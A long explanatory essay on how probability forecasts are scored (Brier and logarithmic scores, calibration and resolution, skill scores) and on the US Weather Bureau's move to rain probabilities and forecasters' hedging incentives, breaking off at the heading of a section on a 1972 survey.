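# How institutions came to reward calibrated uncertainty, and what AI evaluation can borrow

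## How probability forecasts are scored

A probability forecast gives a numerical chance for a defined event, such as a 70% chance of rain in Chicago tomorrow. A categorical forecast names one outcome, such as "rain", without a probability. Weather services issued categorical forecasts for decades, but many now publish probabilities and compare them with what happened, which meteorologists call verification. Intelligence agencies, the UN climate panel, the Bank of England and public health agencies have made similar changes, with mixed results. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a related choice of whether to score a model only on how often its answers are right or also on how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

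The scoring method matters because forecasters adapt to it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a forecaster may end up "playing the system", since it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than what the weather will be. This is usually called hedging, which means stating a probability that differs from one's actual belief to improve a score or avoid blame.

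### What percentage correct leaves out

A categorical forecast is an extreme kind of probability forecast. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, points out that "rain today" implies a probability of 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, whereas "40% chance of rain" leaves 60% for a dry day. The obvious way to score categorical forecasts is to calculate the share that came true. A verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, illustrates this with an invented year in which it rains on 105 of 365 days and the forecaster is right on 304 days, or 83%. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a person who said "no rain" every morning would have been right on 260 days, or 71%.

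Suppose a forecaster says "rain" whenever rain seems likelier than not. The public hears the same word whether the forecaster puts the chance at 55% or 95%, and the scoring is the same too: one point if it rains, none if it stays dry. Publishing the probabilities does not help if the office still counts only whether the outcome with the highest probability happened, a rule that Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call the zero-one score in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 55% can expect the same score for reporting 55%, 95% or 100%, and so neither gains nor loses by being honest.

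### Calibration and resolution

A dry day does not show that a 90% forecast of rain was wrong, since one such forecast in ten should end that way. Verification therefore needs a batch of forecasts. The verifier sorts them by stated probability and counts how often the event followed. Here is an invented batch of 100 days:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Days with rain | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
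| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| All days | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. This forecaster is calibrated at 10% and 50% but overconfident at 90%, where it rained on 14 of 20 days instead of the expected 18. Twenty days is a small sample, but a calibrated forecaster would see 14 or fewer rainy days in only about one in ninety such samples. Meteorologists often plot such a table as a reliability diagram, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts fall on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the stated probabilities were too high.

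Resolution is how well the forecasts separate occasions when the event is likely from those when it is not. In the table, resolution appears as the spread of the values in the last column, which are 10%, 50% and 70%, compared with 30% for all days together.

A forecaster can have calibration without resolution, and vice versa. In this example, the base rate, or long-run frequency of rain, is 30%. Weather forecasters call this climatology. Someone who says "30%" every day will be perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of those days, but the forecast doesn't distinguish wet days from dry ones. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, notes that the base rate is always a reliable forecast but not a very informative one. A forecaster who said 10% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one would have complete resolution but terrible calibration,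 and anyone who noticed the pattern could make the forecasts more accurate by swapping the two numbers.

Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration after the fact, but it cannot improve resolution. A user of the forecasts in the table can learn to read "90%" as 70%. Relabelling cannot help the person who says 30% every day, because those forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Good calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows much about tomorrow.

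### The Brier score

An institution wants one number that improves with both qualities and that forecasters cannot game. The best-known candidate is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not it rains.

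(Brier's own version added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his figures are twice the modern ones. His example used ten actual forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. They scored 0.19, where saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On today's scale that is 0.095 against 0.21.)

The attraction of the score is that it is proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best result by stating the probability they believe. The proof takes a few lines. Let *q* be the probability the forecaster believes and *p* the one the forecaster states. With probability *q* the event happens and the score is (1 − *p*)². With probability 1 − *q* it does not, and the score is *p*². So the expected score is

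*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *p*² − 2*pq* + *q* = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The forecaster cannot change the last term, *q*(1 − *q*), which depends only on how uncertain the event seems. The term (*p* − *q*)² is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. Only an honest forecast therefore gives the best expected score, which makes the score "strictly" proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. Reporting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Reporting 100% adds (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, for a total of 0.20. Reporting 60% also adds 0.04, so overclaiming and underclaiming by the same amount are penalized equally.

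Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, consider the linear score, which uses the plain difference between probability and outcome instead of its square. Under that rule, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a penalty of 0.32 by saying 80% and only 0.20 by saying 100%. Forecasters always get the best expected score by rounding to 0 or 100%, so an office that adopted the linear score would in effect reward its staff for hiding their uncertainty.

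A proper score removes any expected gain in score from hedging, but it penalizes small departures from a forecaster's belief only slightly. The added penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the believed one, so saying 75% while believing 80% raises the expected penalty by only 0.0025. That may not outweigh an outside reason to hedge, such as the anger a forecaster expects after a storm that nobody warned about.

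### Splitting the score into three parts

A single average does not tell a forecaster what to fix. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three terms:

Brier score = calibration term − resolution term + uncertainty.

The calibration term is the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each row of the reliability table, averaged over all forecasts. It measures miscalibration, so zero is best. The resolution term is the average squared gap between each row's observed frequency and the overall base rate, so larger is better. The uncertainty term is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It measures how hard the event is to predict for someone who knows only the base rate, and no forecaster can change it.

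In the table above, only the 90% row is off, by 20 percentage points on a fifth of the days, so the calibration term is 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. The resolution term is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.064. The uncertainty term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The score is 0.008 − 0.064 + 0.21 = 0.154.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* interprets these terms in a way that needs no formula. The calibration term is the improvement in score when every stated probability is replaced with the frequency that actually followed it. In this batch, "90%" becomes 70%, and the score improves by 0.008 to 0.146. The resolution term is the difference between this corrected score and the score from always forecasting the base rate. The base-rate forecast scores 0.21 here, so the resolution term is 0.064. Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits in this way,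 not only those based on squared error.

Brown reports an experiment that shows why it is worth looking at the terms separately. Two forecasters gave probabilities of aircraft icing near large US cities, some for 12 to 18 hours ahead and some for the next 1 to 8 hours. The longer-range forecasts were well calibrated. The short-range ones were too high by an average of 11 percentage points, and icing occurred only about a quarter of the time when the forecasters gave it a 50% chance. Yet the short-range forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21, so ranking the two sets by calibration alone would have favored the less useful one. Part of the difference in score came from a slightly easier set of occasions, but the short-range forecasts also had more resolution (0.07 against 0.05), which more than made up for their poorer calibration (0.02 against 0.01).

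### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily. On a dry day, forecasts of 99% and 99.9% get Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.998, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 100% gets an infinite logarithmic score, and no number of later successes can bring the forecaster's average back down.

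The next table shows the expected scores under four scoring rules for a forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. Higher is better in the first column of scores, and lower is better in the other three.

| Stated chance | Share correct | Linear | Brier | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
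| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | infinite |

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) stress in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that two proper scores can disagree about which of two flawed forecasters is better, and that more data will not settle the disagreement. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time, and one forecaster always says 100% while another always says 70%. The first has the better Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, because 100% is closer to 90% than 70% is. The second has the better logarithmic score, because the first will eventually be certain and wrong, and the logarithmic penalty for that is infinite. Of two public forecasting websites that Waghmare and Ziegel mention, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Propriety does not determine how heavily to penalize confident errors, so whoever chooses the rule has to decide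 that.

### Skill scores

A raw Brier score is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the task was. If an event happens on one day in a hundred, saying "1%" every day scores about 0.01, which would be a spectacular result for rain, and it takes no skill at all. Forecasters deal with this by means of a skill score, the improvement over some simple reference forecast:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference forecast's Brier score).

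The skill score is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as good as the reference, and negative for worse ones. The reference is usually the base rate. The forecaster in the reliability table has a skill score of 1 − 0.154/0.21, or about 0.27, and would reach 0.30 by correcting the overconfident row.

A weak reference can make a forecaster look more skilled. Siegert examined computer forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, using a score related to the Brier score that applies to whole ranges of values. The forecasts had an error of 0.138 degrees, more than a third lower than the 0.22 degrees for a reference based on the average of all those summers. But the summers were getting warmer, so a simple rule based on the previous year's temperature had an error of only 0.18 degrees. The forecasts improved on that rule by less than a quarter.

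If the verifier calculates the base rate from the same days being scored, the skill score is no longer proper, and a forecaster can gain a little by hedging. Gneiting and Raftery note that for the Brier skill score this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Jolliffe and Stephenson point to a simple remedy, taking the base rate from other data, such as earlier years. The reference score is then a constant, which removes the incentive to hedge.

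### Who needs the number

The standard argument for giving users a probability instead of just "rain" or "no rain" is the cost-loss model, which meteorologists have used in some form since the 1920s. In the model, a user can pay *C* for protection that fully prevents the loss *L* that bad weather would otherwise cause. Protecting always costs *C*, and not protecting costs *pL* on average, where *p* is the probability of bad weather. So the user should protect whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

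Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* uses the case where protection costs a tenth of the loss. A user in that position should act on any probability above 10%. A neighbour whose protection costs 60% of the loss should act only on a probability above 60%. On a day with a 30% chance of frost, the first should cover the crop and the second should not, so a forecast of just "frost" or "no frost" would mislead one of them.

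In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks uses a hypothetical set of calibrated forecasts to show what users can lose when a forecaster replaces probabilities with yes-or-no announcements. Bad weather comes on 30% of days, and the forecast probabilities range from 0 to 100%. A user who can spend $100 to avoid a $1,000 loss, and who acts on the probabilities, spends or loses an average of $71 a day. If the forecaster instead announces "bad weather" when the probability is at least 50% and "no bad weather" otherwise, a user who follows the announcements pays for protection on 30% of days and suffers an unprotected loss on 8.8%, for an average of $118 a day. This user would do better to ignore the announcements and protect every day for $100, even though the forecaster's knowledge is the same in both cases. The announcements do no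 harm to a user whose own threshold for buying protection is 50%. In Wilks's view, a forecaster who issues them is in effect making the decision for people whose finances the forecaster does not know.

This argument assumes that the forecasts are calibrated. In the reliability table, the event occurred on only 70% of the twenty days with a 90% forecast. A user whose protection costs 80% of the loss would have protected on those days, but would have done better, on average, not to. The CAWCR guide warns that probabilities may need correction before users can get full value from them. The model is also a simplification. A builder who postpones pouring concrete faces the same choice the next day, and the threshold for such chains of decisions is not just *C*/*L*.

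The Brier and logarithmic scores correspond to different populations of users in this model. Gneiting and Raftery show that the Brier score corresponds to users spread evenly over every ratio of cost to loss from 0 to 1, each protecting when the stated probability exceeds their own ratio. The score is proportional to what these users lose, on average, because they lack perfect foresight. The logarithmic score corresponds to a population weighted heavily towards ratios near 0 and 1, so it suits users whose decision to act depends on whether the chance is one in a thousand or zero.

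## The US Weather Bureau's move to rain probabilities, 1884 to 1965

### Finley's tornado forecasts

Percentage correct came under attack in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an attempt to forecast tornadoes. The Signal Corps ran the national weather service at the time. From March to May, Finley studied the weather map twice a day and declared conditions in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. He scored "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, arranges the 2,803 forecasts like this:

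| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times, or 96.6% of the time: 28 times when he forecast a tornado and 2,680 times when he forecast none. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%, without studying the weather. Gilbert thought Finley had wrongly treated the two kinds of forecast as equally difficult, when occasions without a tornado outnumbered those with one by 54 to 1.

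Gilbert's own measure excludes the 2,680 occasions on which Finley correctly forecast no tornado. The remaining 123 occasions had a tornado forecast, a tornado, or both, and Finley was right on 28 of them, or 23%. Gilbert then corrected for the hits expected by chance. Tornadoes came on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, so Finley's 100 tornado forecasts would have been right about 1.8 times if he had made them at random. Subtracting 1.8 from both 28 and 123 gives 26.2/121.2, or 0.22.

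The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce published another correction that November. Peirce imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random had made the rest, and took the infallible fraction as the score. It equals the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one anyway:

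28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52.

CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* interprets this as a 52% ability to separate the tornado cases from the others.

Both measures give zero to a person who never forecasts a tornado, which fixes the fault Gilbert found. They rate Finley so differently because of his 72 false alarms. Gilbert's measure counts these alongside only 28 hits, so they lower the score a lot, while Peirce's divides them by the 2,752 occasions without a reported tornado, so they hardly affect it. A town that shuts its schools at every warning would have reason to prefer Gilbert's. Finley had too few observers to cover the districts, so some of the 72 may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported.

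The meteorologist Wladimir Köppen, writing in Germany in 1893, doubted that any single number could express the worth of a set of forecasts. He preferred to list what weather had followed each kind of forecast. In Finley's case, a tornado followed 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of the "no tornado" forecasts. If Finley had published those two percentages instead of the two phrases, his Brier score would have been 0.015, better than the 0.018 for always saying "no tornado" and the 0.034 for his categorical forecasts. (This comparison favors him slightly, because the percentages come from the same forecasts that they are used to score.) Finley got a lower percentage correct than he would have by always saying "no tornado", but giving probabilities would have earned him a better Brier score than that strategy, without his knowing anything more about tornadoes.

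### From Nichols to Brier

The debate over Finley soon came to include whether forecasters should state their uncertainty. In 1890 a writer named Nichols argued that a smaller probability is enough to justify a warning when a correct warning saves more relative to the harm from a false one. A chance large enough for a tornado warning might therefore be too small for an ordinary forecast of rain. Nichols regarded words such as "probable" and "possible" as a crude scale of probability, and thought a forecast was more valuable when people knew how certain it was. This reasoning is close to the cost-loss argument, although Nichols still expected the forecaster to decide when a warning was worthwhile.

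*The Early History of Probability Forecasts* (Murphy, 1998) reports that some weather forecasts had included probabilities and odds more than 200 years earlier. Before that paper, meteorologists had generally credited the idea to W. E. Cooke, who in 1906 published an account of forecasts in Western Australia that gave a numerical indication of their uncertainty. Cooke had been Western Australia's government astronomer since 1896, according to *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer* (Hutchison, 1980).

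The Weather Bureau, a civilian agency, took over from the Signal Corps in 1891. By 1920, its office in Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing numerical rain probabilities for the Pecos Valley, according to Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*. C. Hallenbeck described the method that year in the article *Forecasting Precipitation in Percentages of Probability*. Like modern probability forecasts, these attached a percentage to a defined event.

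Glenn Brier, who also worked for the Bureau, argued in 1944 that probabilities would make forecasts more valuable and easier to verify. In a 1950 paper, he introduced what is now called the Brier score. He also discussed how forecasters might tailor their forecasts to improve their scores, a problem that, as far as Murphy could tell, nobody had raised in the debate over Finley.

Forty-five years passed between Hallenbeck's article and the national program. One obstacle was that an office that counted correct forecasts could not credit a well-judged 30% chance of rain. Brier's method removed this obstacle, and Stallard says it came into general use. But Brier had proposed probabilities mainly for verification. Stallard credits another meteorologist, J. C. Thompson, with proposing them to make forecasts more useful to the people who received them.

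The other obstacles had more to do with people. Hazen Bedke, who directed the Bureau's western region, wrote in 1965 that he knew of no scientific opposition to probability forecasts, only a fear that the public would not understand them. Stallard, who led the Bureau's trial in Philadelphia, thought forecasters too often said flatly "rain" or "no rain" to avoid criticism, even when they could not make that call accurately. When they did qualify a forecast, the wording was unclear, because "chance" meant 50% to some forecasters and less than 20% to others. Bedke and Stallard both favored probabilities, so their accounts of the resistance come from one side. Still, neither complaint was about whether forecasters could assign accurate probabilities, which several offices had been testing since the 1950s.

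### The trials

*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) dates the first regular public rain probabilities of this period to 1955, when the Travelers Weather Service, a private forecaster, began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut. The Weather Bureau's Los Angeles office followed in 1956 and its San Francisco office in 1957. Winkler and Murphy give no calibration results for the three cities, but Halbert Root studied the San Francisco forecasts over four winters, from 1956–57 to 1959–60, and concluded that experienced forecasters could use their judgment to assign economically useful probabilities of rain up to two days ahead.

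Frederick Sanders ran a similar test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1955 and 1956. His instructors gave probabilities for rain, wind, temperature, cloud height and other conditions, mostly over 24 hours. Diemer (1965), in *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting*, reproduces the reliability diagrams, and the instructors' points lie close to the diagonal. A student who had never made forecasts before, and had seen only a few weeks of weather charts, was also fairly well calibrated up to three days ahead. Good calibration therefore did not seem to require years of forecasting experience.

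Forecasters in Salt Lake City had attached confidence ratings to their forecasts as early as the winter of 1949–50. The office's rain probabilities between October 1960 and September 1964 were most reliable from 0 to 20%. Above 20%, the forecasters overestimated the chance of rain, and they did so by more as the stated probability rose.

The Philadelphia trial has the most complete published figures. Four times a day from February 1963 to January 1965, the forecaster on duty gave probabilities of measurable precipitation at Philadelphia International Airport for successive periods, most of them 12 hours long. Forecasters mostly used steps of 10 percentage points, with finer steps near zero, and Stallard discouraged them from saying 0% or 100% except for the nearest period. The table compares their forecasts with what happened, for periods starting 12 and 24 hours after the time of the weather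 map they worked from. Some counts end in a half because Stallard split the forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the neighboring rows.

| Stated chance | Forecasts, 12–24 hours | Rain followed | Forecasts, 24–36 hours | Rain followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 18 | 89% | – | – |
| 90% | 41 | 83% | 15 | 80% |
| 80% | 35 | 80% | 19 | 84% |
| 70% | 32 | 69% | 29 | 69% |
| 60% | 61 | 61% | 70 | 50% |
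| 50% | 23 | 52% | 24 | 54% |
| 40% | 49 | 37% | 55 | 44% |
| 30% | 67.5 | 33% | 70 | 34% |
| 20% | 157 | 19% | 196.5 | 25% |
| 10% | 197.5 | 10% | 303.5 | 11% |
| Under 10% | 781 | 3% | 680 | 5% |

For forecasts made 12 to 24 hours ahead, every probability up to 80% was within 3 percentage points of how often it rained. Above 80%, the forecasters were somewhat overconfident, although they made only 59 such forecasts. Forecasts made 36 to 48 hours ahead were less well calibrated. Rain followed 31% of the 50% forecasts and 52% of the 60% forecasts, but there were only 16 and 27 of them, respectively.

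Stallard also compared the forecasters with the base rate. Their Brier score was 41% better than that of the base-rate forecast at 12 to 24 hours, 33% better at 24 to 36 hours and 5% better at 36 to 48 hours. The base rate came from the previous 20 years, when precipitation was a little more common than during the trial, which raised these figures by about a percentage point. Poor calibration explains little of the decline. At 36 to 48 hours, miscalibration added error equal to 4% of the base-rate score, and imperfect resolution added 91%. The forecasters had sensibly moved their probabilities toward the base rate as they knew less, so their forecasts stayed fairly well calibrated but gave the public little information.

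On this evidence, Stallard recommended coarser steps for longer ranges. A public forecast for the next 24 hours could use every multiple of 10%, but one for 36 to 48 hours ahead should use steps of 20 points from 20% to 80%, because the average forecaster could not reliably make finer distinctions.

### A score that forecasters could not beat

In June 1965 George Cressman, the Bureau's director of national meteorological services, sent the regional directors a memo saying he wanted probabilities in forecasts wherever appropriate. *Final Report on Precipitation Probability Test Programs* (Diemer, 1966) reprints the memo. Cressman expected research to reduce forecast errors, but in the meantime he wanted the Bureau to tell the public how uncertain its forecasts were. He thought most people would find published verification statistics hard to understand or use, and that probabilities were the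 most practical way to express the uncertainty. He added that the public would need educating first, and that some forecasters would need brief training.

The western region, with headquarters in Salt Lake City, prepared a six-month trial and sent its forecasters a technical note by Edward Diemer in September. Diemer began from the categorical forecasts they already made. If "no rain" proves correct 95% of the time and "rain" 60% of the time, the forecaster has sorted all days into two groups, one with a 5% chance of rain and one with a 60% chance. Diemer saw no reason to stop at two groups, given evidence that forecasters could make finer distinctions. He also objected to how forecasters chose their words, because two who agreed completely about the weather could publish different forecasts. One would mention snow at the slightest possibility because it seemed important to the public, while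 another wanted much stronger evidence.

Diemer then turned to the question he expected forecasters to ask first, which was how to bias their forecasts to get the best score with the least effort. The answer was that the score could not be "beat", "played" or "biased". The region would use a version of the Brier score, and Diemer showed its effect with five groups of 100 forecasts:

| Stated chance | Days with rain in 100 | Score |
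|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 30 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 50 | 0.26 |
| 30% | 30 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

If it rains on 30 of 100 days, a forecaster who says 40% every day gets a penalty of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 on each wet day and 0.4² = 0.16 on each dry one. That adds up to 30 × 0.36 + 70 × 0.16 = 22, or 0.22 per day. Saying 30% every day gives 30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09 = 21, or 0.21 per day. Lower is better, so the forecaster scores better by giving the honest figure of 30%.

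Diemer anticipated that readers might mistake the table for evidence that overforecasting improves a forecaster's score. The second row, where rain was forecast too often, has a better score than the perfectly calibrated first row, 0.22 against 0.24, only because its weather was easier to predict. To overforecast on purpose, a forecaster would have to conclude that the chance of rain is 30% and then announce 40%. Announcing 30% on those same days would have given a better score of 0.21.

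This example illustrates numerically the proof that the Brier score is proper. It also shows how lightly the score penalizes small departures from an honest forecast, since adding 10 percentage points to the forecast every day raised the penalty by only 0.01.

Forecasts had to be informative as well as honest, since a forecaster who always gave the base rate would also be calibrated. Diemer included an example in which the base rate was 10% and the forecaster gave 10%, 50%, 20%, 5% and 5% on five occasions. Rain fell only on the second. The forecaster scored 0.061, compared with 0.170 for saying 10% each time, an improvement of 64%. Nearly all of the gain came from the rainy occasion, where saying 50% instead of 10% cut the penalty from 0.81 to 0.25. Saying 20% on the third occasion, when it stayed dry, raised the penalty only slightly.

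Diemer's summary was that forecasters score best by moving as far from the base rate as possible, toward 0 and 100%, while staying reliable. Some forecasters seem to have moved away from the base rate at the expense of reliability. In December the region reminded its stations that forecasts should be closer to the base rate at longer ranges, and that forecasters usually overforecast considerably at the higher probabilities. It added that where rain falls only 4% of the time, even a 20% forecast means five times the normal chance.

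### Objections and replies

Forecasters objected that they had no objective method for calculating a probability of rain. Diemer granted that this was a valid scientific point but replied that most weather forecasts depended partly on judgment, and that the Bureau would issue very few if it allowed only objective ones. The studies in San Francisco, in Salt Lake City and at MIT had shown that judgment could produce reliable probabilities. Diemer recommended starting with a statistical estimate where one existed and then adjusting it. Sanders had written that he knew of no objective prediction that a forecaster could not improve in this way.

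They also doubted that anyone could tell 2% from 5%, or 10% from 20%. Diemer replied by citing the same studies, which support him well for low probabilities. Salt Lake City's forecasters did best in that range, and Philadelphia's could separate occasions with a 3% chance of rain from those with a 10% or 20% chance. The studies support him less well for high probabilities and longer-range forecasts, where the Philadelphia results led Stallard to propose coarser steps.

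Forecasters generally agreed that industry could use probabilities, but many doubted that the "man on the street" would understand or want them. Diemer conceded that a small minority would always want the forecaster to make their decisions for them, but he believed that most people could learn. He wrote that the vast majority had accepted probabilities wherever forecasters had introduced them properly, though he gave no survey results to support this. Seattle used probabilities in all its local forecasts, San Francisco in winter, and St. Louis in its local and zone forecasts, but a city's continued use of them does not show that its residents understood them.

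Diemer also warned forecasters never to quote odds, because people confuse "2 to 1" for rain (a 67% chance of rain) with "2 to 1" against it (33%).

### The nationwide launch

Histories of weather forecasting usually date the national program to 1965. Winkler and Murphy give that year, and *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes a program from 1965 in which forecasters routinely produced rain probabilities and gave them to the public. The change was more gradual in the West, where a trial ran from October 1965 to March 1966 under instructions that the test forecasts were "not for public release". At the end of December, the regional office still expected most local forecasts to include probabilities only after this practice period. Some western cities already published them, but the public elsewhere in the region would have had to wait until at least the spring of 1966.

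The trial was large enough to test ordinary offices, not only the enthusiasts who had volunteered for earlier experiments. Six forecast centers sent guidance to 26 local stations, which made their own forecasts for five periods over the next 72 hours. Diemer reports that for periods up to 36 hours ahead, the local forecasters improved on the base rate by an average of 21%, compared with 14% for the centers' guidance. From 36 to 72 hours, the figures were 6% and 3%. These are averages of each station's percentage, so a station with little rain counted as much as a wet one. Skill varied considerably between stations, and Diemer advised against setting a single lead time beyond which every office should copy the guidance.

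Sixteen other stations took part in a shorter trial from January to March. Diemer concluded that nearly all stations in the two trials had become proficient, though two stations had supplied too little data to judge.

### What the probability refers to

A rain probability can be checked only if the forecaster defines "rain", the place and the period. In the western trial, "rain" meant at least 0.01 inches of precipitation in the official rain gauge during the forecast period, usually 12 hours. A trace of drizzle did not count, nor did a downpour that missed the gauge. Diemer had already worried about this in the September note. In a city like Salt Lake City, between mountains and a lake, the chance of rain varies a good deal between neighborhoods, and a single airport gauge may represent some of them badly.

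Winkler and Murphy give the official definition for public forecasts as the average point probability of measurable precipitation in the forecast area. A point probability is the chance of at least 0.01 inches at one particular spot. If the area contains *K* spots with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the official number is

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ) ÷ *K*.

In practice, forecasters generally assumed the chance was the same everywhere in the area, so "30%" meant a 30% chance at any given address. Forecasters who thought the chances differed could issue separate numbers for different parts of the area, but few did.

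The average point probability always equals the share of the area that the forecaster expects, on average, to get wet. It can be very different from the chance of rain somewhere in the area. Suppose a forecaster is certain that showers will wet three of ten gauges but has no idea which three. Each gauge has a 30% chance, so the official forecast is 30%, although rain somewhere is certain. Now suppose there is a 30% chance of a storm that would wet all ten gauges, and otherwise no rain at all. The official forecast is again 30%, and so is the chance of rain somewhere. Someone planning a picnic at one spot can treat the two forecasts alike, but a highway department responsible for every road in the area needs to know whether rain somewhere is certain or only 30% likely.

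In the winter of 1972–73, Winkler and Murphy asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis to give both kinds of probability for an area with 20 rain gauges. Across 771 sets of forecasts, the forecasters' average point probabilities were quite reliable, but their probabilities of rain somewhere in the area were considerably too low on average. This favors the official definition, at least as a number that forecasters could estimate well. That definition was less successful as a shared convention, since fewer than half of the forecasters in a national survey preferred it and members of the public often had another meaning in mind.

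The choice of a point also affected verification. At a single gauge it either rains or it doesn't, so a 30% forecast for scattered showers always looks partly wrong, even if exactly three-tenths of the city gets wet. Stallard scored Philadelphia's forecasts against ten stations between Baltimore and Newark, and the improvement over the base rate rose from 40% to 55%. Part of this gain was automatic, because the share of ten stations with rain varies less than the result at one station. Stallard had also changed the definition of rain to at least 0.05 inches or more than an hour of precipitation, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

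## Forecasters' incentives at the National Weather Service and The Weather Channel

In 1965 the Weather Bureau's western region assured its forecasters that they could not improve their Brier scores by misstating their beliefs. But forecasters also served the public, who would never see those scores and might well complain when rain spoiled their plans. In a 1972 survey of forecasters at the National Weather Service, as the Bureau was by then called, about half of those who replied were influenced by how they thought the public read their probabilities.

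### Two meanings of hedging

In meteorology, hedging means misstating one's belief in a forecast, a sense Murphy and Edward Epstein used in a 1967 paper. Wilson and Ebert, in *What does "hedging" a forecast mean*, contrast this with the everyday sense of avoiding a commitment. A "60% chance of rain" can sound like a hedge in the everyday sense, but it isn't one in the meteorological sense if the forecaster believes it. A categorical forecast almost always is, because forecasters are seldom certain.

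Jolliffe's *Playing the score* compares two statements about hedging in Murphy and Epstein's paper that seem to conflict. One is that forecasters should not hedge. The other, which goes back to a panel discussion reported in 1952, is that forecasters evaluated with a particular score should be expected to hedge if doing so improves their score. An office can accept both if it uses a proper score, because honest forecasts then give the best expected result. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008) trace the concept of a proper score back at least to a 1968 paper by Robert Winkler and Murphy.

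Scores for yes-or-no forecasts can give forecasters very different incentives. Wilson and Ebert list the probability at which a forecaster should switch from "no rain" to "rain" to do best on each score. The threshold is 50% for percentage correct. It is 0% for the hit rate, the share of rainy days that the forecaster predicted, so the best strategy is to say "rain" every day. It is 100% for the false alarm ratio, the share of "rain" forecasts followed by dry weather, so the forecaster should say "rain" only when certain.

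A proper score removes the incentive to hedge only for forecasters who care about nothing else. Suppose a forecaster also dreads complaints on wet days, and the complaints are worse the lower the stated probability was. If *q* is the probability the forecaster believes, *p* the one stated, and *k*(1 − *p*) the cost of complaints when it rains, the expected total penalty is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) + *kq*(1 − *p*).

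This is smallest when *p* = *q* + *kq*/2. If *k* is 0.5, a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% minimizes it by forecasting 25%. The exaggeration adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score but reduces the expected penalty from complaints by 0.005. The forecaster therefore has an incentive to exaggerate, even though the Brier score itself is proper.

### The 1972 survey

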